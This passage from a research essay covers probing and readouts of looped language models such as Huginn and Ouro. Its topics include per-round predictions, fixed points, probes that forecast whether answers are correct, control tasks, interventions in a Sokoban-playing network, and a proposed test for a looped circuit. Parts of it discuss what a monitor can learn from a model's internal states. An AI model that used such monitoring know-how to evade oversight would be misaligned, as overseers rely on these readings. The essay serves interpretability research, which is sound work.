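Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) provide good evidence in *Learning from Recurrence* that the later rounds matter. They converted a standard model, OLMo-2-1B, into a looped one with seven input layers, four looped layers and five output layers, and trained it further with a varying number of rounds, four on average. They then had the model write answers using four rounds per token and took a readout after each round, without changing what it wrote.

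At 95.6% of positions, the most likely token was the same after each of the four rounds. Where the final choice differed from the first, it was among the first round's top five tokens 99.4% of the time. Yet using four rounds per token instead of one raised the share of problems the model solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.9% to 56.2%.

The two results are compatible because a wrong token affects everything after it. In a 200-token answer, 4.4% is about nine tokens, and one of them may be a digit or the choice between adding and multiplying. The readouts also understate the difference between one round and four, because they follow the text that the four-round model wrote, while a model running with one round would have to continue from its own mistakes.

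Chen and colleagues then trained the looped layers to produce in one round the answers that the model had written using four. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 48.5% with one round and 62.7% with four. So the model can learn to do some of the later rounds' work in the first, which would be surprising if each round had to perform a separate step that depended on the previous one. It didn't learn to do all of that work in the first round, since accuracy was still much higher with four.

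More rounds don't always improve a readout. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this on the tokens of the prompt, where the true next token is known. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% in the first round to 62.0%. The smaller base version of Ouro was best at round 3 or 4, and running it for six rounds reduced its accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%. The versions of Ouro trained to write out their reasoning generally predicted the prompt best in round 1 or 2. In the smaller of these, the later rounds corrected the prediction for 7.0% of tokens but made a correct prediction wrong for 9.1%. The test measures how well a model predicts text it is reading, not how well it solves problems, so it doesn't show that the reasoning versions would answer better with one round. But a monitor shouldn't assume that the last readout is the model's best prediction, because for 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, some earlier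 round had the right token and the last round didn't.

### Looking for intermediate results

If a model works out (3 + 4) × 2 one step per round, a readout might show 7 in an early round and 14 in a later one. The rounds would then form a readable chain of steps, like the written reasoning of an ordinary model.

Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a chain in Huginn, using both the logit lens and the model's own output layers, and found little evidence of one. According to Olszowiec and colleagues' summary, the readouts oscillated and depended on which looped layer they came from. Some of this inconsistency is expected, because only the last of the four looped layers normally feeds the output layers. Reading the other three raises the same problem as reading the middle of a standard transformer.

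The later experiments, which read whole rounds, give smoother results but don't reveal a chain of steps either. Chen and colleagues found that the rounds mostly shift probability among tokens that were already plausible as the next word. In the example, 7 would appear in a readout only if it were a candidate for the next word. If the model is about to write 14, 7 need not appear, even if the model has computed it and is using it. Readouts are therefore a poor way to find intermediate results, and the missing chain doesn't show whether the model computes them.

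Researchers can also try to calculate how a state will affect the final output, rather than the model's immediate output. Wang and Reid (2026) did this with a Jacobian lens, which uses a linear approximation of the remaining computation. Olszowiec and colleagues reported that the approximation held for only about two rounds in Huginn and failed at the boundaries between Ouro's rounds. Ouro's states were still directly readable with its own output layers, so an observer can learn what Ouro would output at the end of a round without being able to use this linear method to trace how the rest of the loop will use the state.

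### Fixed points

A loop may bring its state to a fixed point, a state that another round leaves unchanged. For example, a round might halve a single-number state and then add e. If e is 3, a state that starts at 0 becomes 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. A state that starts at 100 becomes 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on, also approaching 6. After ten rounds, the two states are about 5.99 and 6.09.

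Blayney and colleagues (2026) found this kind of behaviour in Huginn and in a Llama model converted to use loops, but not in Ouro. Each layer in the loop approached its own fixed point. The state therefore still changes from layer to layer within a round, but each layer's output stays nearly the same from one late round to the next. They also found that each round repeats stages of processing like those of an unlooped model.

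Olszowiec and colleagues measured convergence by comparing the size of the last steps with the size of the first. They counted a token's state as settled if the last steps were less than a quarter as large:

| Model | Tokens whose state settles |
|---|---|
| Huginn, Parcae, Rec-OLMo | 98–100% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 93–96% |
| Ouro-1.4B | 10–19% |

A looped model's state and its prediction do not necessarily settle at the same time. Most of Ouro-1.4B's predictions settle in the first round, while its state keeps changing. In Huginn, almost every state settles, but the most likely token changes about 1.5 times as the state settles.

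In the one-number example, the fixed point is 2e whatever the starting value, so a re-read loop can end in a state that depends on the prompt but not on where it started. If the round only halved the state, without adding e, every prompt would end at 0. A carry loop has to avoid that because the state is its only copy of the prompt. When Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt, Huginn still answered normally even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. At four times, the Ouro models produced broken text or fluent text about something else.

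When Huginn's state converges, an observer who has the state from a late round can predict the next one by copying it. Recovering the states from the first rounds is much harder, because very different early states lead to nearly the same late one. In the example, an observer who sees the tenth state rounded to the nearest whole number gets 6 from both starting points.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

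Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether probes could predict if the answer a model was working towards would be correct, which no single readout shows. A version of Ouro-2.6B with additional reinforcement learning answered synthetic logic questions that gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin recorded the states after three of the 48 layers in all four rounds, averaged them over the tokens, and trained a linear probe on the resulting 24,576 numbers.

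In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe read everything up to the line marked as the final answer. Kirin found that 56% of the answers in one large set stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could succeed by recognising an answer instead of forecasting one. The new version used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion.

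On the first set of questions, the probe gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 75.8% of the time. Scoring answers by the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens gave 51.5%, little better than chance. But a probe that only recognises hard questions would also do well on this measure.

Kirin tested this with 1,164 new questions. Simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, together with the token probabilities scored 68.1%. The probe scored 68.3%. Combining all of these scored 73.4%, which is 5.3 points higher than without the probe. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.6 to 10.9, so adding the probe may not improve the score.

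Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. The probe ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 such pairs. This signal is real, but it is also in the visible text, since a simple classifier that counted words in the question and the same 48 tokens was right in 75% of the pairs. Both seem to have detected how soon the model would reach a conclusion. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first and 52% of the time when it didn't.

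The result has not carried over to other settings so far. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on another version of Ouro. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Kirin fixed most of the main analyses before seeing the data and reports the failures as fully as the successes, which makes the work more useful than its headline figure alone. On this evidence, a monitor that can read the start of the written reasoning gains little for this purpose from also reading the states.

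### Moving a probe between rounds

Because a looped model uses the same layer in every round, a researcher can train a probe on one round and apply it to another. Kirin did this with a different task that had more data available. The probe had to pick the best of several finished answers to a question, and random choice would have succeeded 28% of the time.

At layer 8, the probe's accuracy was 40% in round 1, 56% in round 2 and 63% in round 3, the last of which is about the same as for the last layers in round 4. The round 1 result is weaker than the comparison with 28% suggests, because probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%. Accuracy also rose with the number of rounds in three other versions of Ouro and, less steeply, in Huginn, from 33% in the first round to 44% in the eighth.

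Probes trained on rounds 2 and 3 worked as well in round 4 as a probe trained on round 4. A probe trained on round 1 did 11 to 21 percentage points worse. In the reverse test, a probe trained on round 4 did about as well in round 1 as round 1's own probe at layers 16 and 24, but 4.5 points worse at layer 8. These results are evidence against Kirin's initial idea that round 1 might store the information in a different form.

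The likely explanation is that all four rounds use much the same direction, but the signal in round 1 is faint. Suppose good and bad answers differ by 0.2 along that direction in round 1 and by 2 in round 4, with equal noise in both. A probe trained on round 1 has to find a difference of 0.2 among 2,048 noisy numbers, so it will fit a lot of noise. A probe trained on round 4 finds the direction easily, and that direction is also the best one to use in round 1, although the faint signal limits accuracy there. Kirin notes that changes of scale between rounds or the short training of the probes could produce the same pattern.

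An experiment by Ouro's developers, which Kirin also discusses, showed a similar asymmetry. The model's attention layers process each new token using stored information about earlier tokens, normally with a separate store for each round. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy hardly changed when all four rounds used only the last round's store, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.9% to 18.7% when they used only the first round's.

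The layers also seem to keep their roles across rounds. Olszowiec and colleagues described each attention head (a component that selects which earlier tokens to use) by eight statistics about where it attends. In every model, a head changed less from round to round than it differed from other heads. They tested only the last layer of each loop, so the earlier layers might behave differently. The gates of the looped circuit keep their labels by design, but a language model's shared weights guarantee only that a layer applies the same function each round, so experiments like these have to test whether it does the same job on different states.

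### Predicting the parts that nobody recorded

Kirin's probe transfers from one round to another, but it still needs the states from the round in which it makes its prediction. It also learns from some answers to predict others at the same places in the network, whereas the circuit probe of Kratsios and colleagues learns from readings at some places to predict the readings at others. Two experiments on open models would come closer to predicting readings at unobserved places.

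In the first experiment, a researcher could record the states after rounds 1 and 4 of Chen and colleagues' model, train a predictor to name the most likely token after round 2, and test it on new texts. The predictor must not use the model's weights, so that it has only what an auditor with a few saved states would have. The score should count only positions where the most likely token changes between rounds, which are about 44 in every 1,000. Copying the final token would be right at 95.6% of positions or more, so a predictor that had learned nothing about the loop would score very well on the full set.

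The second would hide labels. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers in each of four rounds, for a total of 192 layer applications. The researcher could label each one by where its attention mostly goes, for example to the previous token, to the start of the text or elsewhere. The researcher would then give a probe 60 of the labels, along with the recorded states and the order of the layers, and the probe would predict the other 132.

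The rounds share weights and each layer seems to keep its role across them, so the probe could copy a hidden label from the same layer in another round. If the 60 visible labels come from random places, this is possible for about 68% of the hidden ones. It would be better to reveal the labels of 15 whole layers, in all four rounds, and hide those of the other 33. The baseline should be a rule that gives each hidden layer the label of the nearest visible one. The researcher has every true label, so they can count the mistakes directly and don't need an error bound like the one for the circuit. If the probe beats the baseline, the states and labels of some layers carry information about the roles of others beyond what their position gives, whereas a circuit with randomly chosen gates lacks such information.

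## Tests of whether a probe reads the computation

In the equality checker described earlier, every gate in the bottom row is an XNOR and every other gate is an AND. A probe could label the whole circuit correctly from each gate's row alone, without using any output bits. High accuracy on hidden nodes therefore doesn't show that a probe has used anything the network computes. The probe may have memorised labels, relied on where nodes are in the graph, or computed the answer itself from the network's inputs.

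### Memorised labels

Suppose a researcher records a looped circuit for ten rounds, treats each gate in each round as a separate example, and trains a probe on a random 80% of the examples. Almost every gate in the test set then also appears in the training set, in other rounds and with the same label. A probe that can recognise individual gates can therefore predict most of the test labels by memorising the label of each gate.

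Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with the same problem in language. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. To find out how much a probe could memorise, they also gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it these control labels, so a probe had to recognise each word and remember its tag. They defined

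- selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real labels and by more than 20 on random ones, so its small advantage may come from memorization alone. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not do so consistently. On ELMo, linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

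Researchers have since disagreed about what control labels measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language because the best model for them only memorises each word's label, while in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had rated the most selective scored 74.48% on control labels, which would have made it the least selective by that measure. The paper questions whether a control score depends only on the probe. This objection seems right, because any word-by-word labelling is easier to learn from a hidden state that clearly identifies the word.

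*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, based on both how well a probe predicts the labels and how complex it has to be. Control labels are still used, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists them first among its standards for probing research.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control labels are unnecessary when the training and test sets have no words in common. The same applies to a circuit if all ten rounds of a gate go into the test set together, because remembering the other gates' names doesn't help. Control labels are still useful for checking the split. With four equally likely random labels, every probe should score about 25% on the hidden gates, and a higher score means some of the hidden gates' labels have leaked into training.

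### Position in the graph

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how much of a probe's success came from a hidden state's position in the reasoning. They took hidden states from the written reasoning of the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled each state by whether the resulting answer was correct, and trained a linear probe to predict this label. Early states led to correct answers more often than late ones, so a probe could do fairly well using only an estimate of how far into the reasoning a state came from.

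Averaged over 25 tasks, the probe gave a successful state a higher score than an unsuccessful one 83.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Mehrafarin and Konstas gave all states at the same position one random label, a new probe scored 61.5%. When they instead shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate, the score was 55.2%. Position therefore explains only a small part of the average result. On a task about Boolean expressions, however, the real probe scored 71% and the probe with one random label per position scored 61%, a gap of 10 points compared with 22 on average.

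The equivalent baseline for a circuit receives the graph and the visible labels but no output bits. One version is the same graph network with every gate's real output replaced by a 1, so that its mixed values depend only on the wiring. A stronger version also uses each gate's row, its place in the row and the labels of the nearest visible gates. *Excess Separability* (2026) supports using the stronger version, although it addresses a different problem, detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. It requires a comparison with the best classifier built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

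The choice of hidden gates matters just as much. The bottom three rows of a tree of height 10 form 128 separate subtrees of seven gates. Suppose the builder picked one gate type at random for all the gates in each subtree. If the researcher hides one gate in ten at random, nearly every hidden gate has visible gates in its own subtree, and copying one of their labels is right almost every time. If the researcher hides whole subtrees, copying a label from a neighbouring subtree is right about 25% of the time. A test on scattered gates measures how well a method fills small gaps, which is much easier than predicting a part of the circuit that nobody has examined.

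Mehrafarin and Konstas also held out whole groups, because states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. They divided the questions into five sets and tested each set with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe was tested on states from a chain it had trained on.

A researcher can also hold out late rounds, but if the network loops, these may repeat earlier ones. The three-gate circuit repeats its first three rounds forever, so training a probe on rounds 1 to 3 and testing it on rounds 4 to 6 would reuse the training data. Huginn's state converges, so its late rounds are nearly identical too. A safer test starts the network from a new input and discards any round whose state closely matches one used in training.

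### Answers the probe works out for itself

Suppose a hidden state holds two bits, x and y, and the network hasn't computed their XOR. A linear probe can't predict the XOR from this state, but a probe with two ReLU units can compute it exactly, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network computed it. Using only linear probes prevents this mistake, but a linear probe can still compute some quantities that the network hasn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that the depth of nested brackets in a text is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe can therefore compute the depth from any state that contains the two counts. A useful check is to train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input. If it does equally well there, its success on the hidden state is no evidence that the network computed the answer.

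This danger is smaller for gate labels than for intermediate values that the network may never have produced, because a probe that works out a gate's type from its inputs and output is relying on what the gate did.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how much an unrestricted map can achieve in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher learns an alignment map, which converts the network's state into new coordinates with a separate block for each of the algorithm's variables, then runs the network on two inputs and copies one block from one run into the other. The test counts as a success if the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's does when the corresponding variable is copied.

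They proved that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The proof has further conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set.
- Different inputs give different states at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

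Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions broadly realistic for language models.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, though, learned maps often did work on new inputs. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. With an eight-layer map, an algorithm for this task aligned almost perfectly with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only with trained models. Some alignments failed. For example, the alignment of an algorithm for another task stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity.

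Their test already involves changing the network's state, so intervention doesn't remove the need to limit how powerful the map can be. They see no principled way to set that limit. A practical safeguard is to test the map on an untrained network with the same architecture. If it works equally well there, its success isn't evidence about what training produced.

### Changing the state

Even with a simple probe, intervention is the best way to test whether the network uses the information the probe detects. The researcher changes the network's internal state so that the probe's prediction changes, then checks whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8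 grid, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. The network learned from rewards and has no built-in model of the game. It runs its three layers for three rounds before each move.

Each layer's state has 32 numbers for every square of the board. From these, a linear probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and, if so, in which direction. Another probe predicted the player's future moves onto the square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games with different levels. The probes did far better than ones trained on the raw board. When the network had to wait for five moves at the start of a level, the predictions improved over the 15 extra rounds, as expected if the network was refining a plan.

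Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one that the network would normally solve by the short route. They made 25 designs for the player's route and 25 for a box's route, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 levels of each type. To make the network take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the state at squares on the short route, and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

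| Layer changed | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plans the probes decode. The random vectors are an important baseline, because they succeeded about 30% of the time in five of the six cases. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route can keep the network from taking it. The trained vectors' success rate was 71 percentage points higher than the random vectors' for the player's route at layer 3, but only 25 points higher for the box's route at layer 1. The 200 levels in each set also amount to fewer than 200 independent tests, since each design is shared by eight levels.

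### What an intervention leaves open

Controlling a network's moves through probes can show that it acts on a plan without showing how it made the plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another network of this type and controlled its moves through similar probes. They call the result conclusive evidence that the network has a plan and acts on it, but very little evidence that it searches, meaning that it compares several plans and chooses the best. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once or gave them values.

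Taufeeque and colleagues' evidence for search came from their network's behaviour. It sometimes walked in circles early in a level, and about three quarters of these circles disappeared when it was given six extra steps to compute before moving. This suggests the network was circling to gain time, though they couldn't rule out that it was following a complicated set of rules of thumb instead of searching. Bush and colleagues think their network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, but they base this on examples of how the decoded plans grew, not on the interventions.

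Interventions that delete information are even harder to interpret. In an example from Jiang, a state contains the same bit twice, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail, but a new probe can find the bit in the second copy. If the network uses the second copy, its behaviour won't change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the bit. Real networks behaved similarly. In a small network trained to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, a probe retrained after the deletion scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion.

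Jiang's remedy is to delete directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the loss of accuracy with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting the probe directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting random ones reduced it by less than 3%. The remedy covers only information that a linear probe can find.

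Even a successful change may work for the wrong reason. Barez and colleagues explain that it can alter several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

In a circuit, the bit the experimenter changes also determines which gate is tested. Flipping gate a's output and observing the root tests the root's gate, because the effect on the root doesn't depend on how a computed its output. To test whether a is an XOR, the experimenter has to control a's inputs, as in the value-injection method.

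### A test for the looped circuit

Kratsios and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper gives no evidence of how accurately their probe labels hidden gates. A test would be easy to run, because whoever builds the circuits knows every gate's label.

A tree of height 8 has 255 gates. The researcher could build 100 such circuits by choosing every gate at random from AND, OR, XOR and NAND, and another 100 by choosing one type at random for each row. A gate's position is all a predictor needs to infer its type in the second set, but carries no information about its type in the first. Each circuit should start from its own random tape.

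Below the top seven gates, the tree divides into eight subtrees of 31 gates. The researcher hides every label in one subtree, trains the probe on the labels everywhere else, and repeats this for each subtree. The probe still receives the hidden gates' output bits from one round, as in the set-up of Kratsios and colleagues. The researcher should run the test with both their Laplacian and the normalised one, because most gates have too little traffic under their Laplacian for the gates' bits to matter. Only hidden gates count towards the score.

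| Comparison | Random circuits | Row circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and visible labels, no output bits | 25% | 100% |
| Same probe, trained and scored on random control labels | 25% | 25% |
| Best possible prediction from one round | about 44% | 100% |

In the row circuits, even a perfect score wouldn't show that the probe uses the activity, because the baseline without output bits also scores perfectly. The random circuits are a better test, because the baseline scores 25% there and the most a probe can be expected to score is 44%. A probe that scores 40% has gained 15 of those 19 points. With 100 circuits, the margin of error would be roughly 0.6 points if mistakes at different gates are independent. They may not be, because all the gates in a circuit share a tape, so the researcher should calculate the margin from the 100 circuit scores. A score clearly above 44% would suggest a leak.

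A probe that reaches 44% uses the activity well but gets most of the gates wrong, so it hasn't recovered the circuit. Recovery requires more data, for example the base bits and all the outputs from 20 rounds, each with a new random tape. A gate in the bottom row then receives all four input pairs with about 99% probability. Gates higher up may need more rounds because their inputs are less evenly distributed, so the score should cover only gates for which the recorded bits leave only one candidate. Checking each candidate against the record would label all of these gates correctly. A reasonable standard for recovery, fixed before the test, is that the probe labels at least 95% of them correctly in subtrees where it had no labels.

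The researcher can then replace a hidden XOR with an AND, rerun the circuit from the same tapes, and apply the trained probe without refitting it. The gate's position and the visible labels stay the same, so a probe that relies on them will still predict XOR, whereas one that has learned to infer gates from activity should switch to AND. The second probe's predictions for the gates between the replaced one and the root should stay the same, even though many of those gates' bits will have changed.
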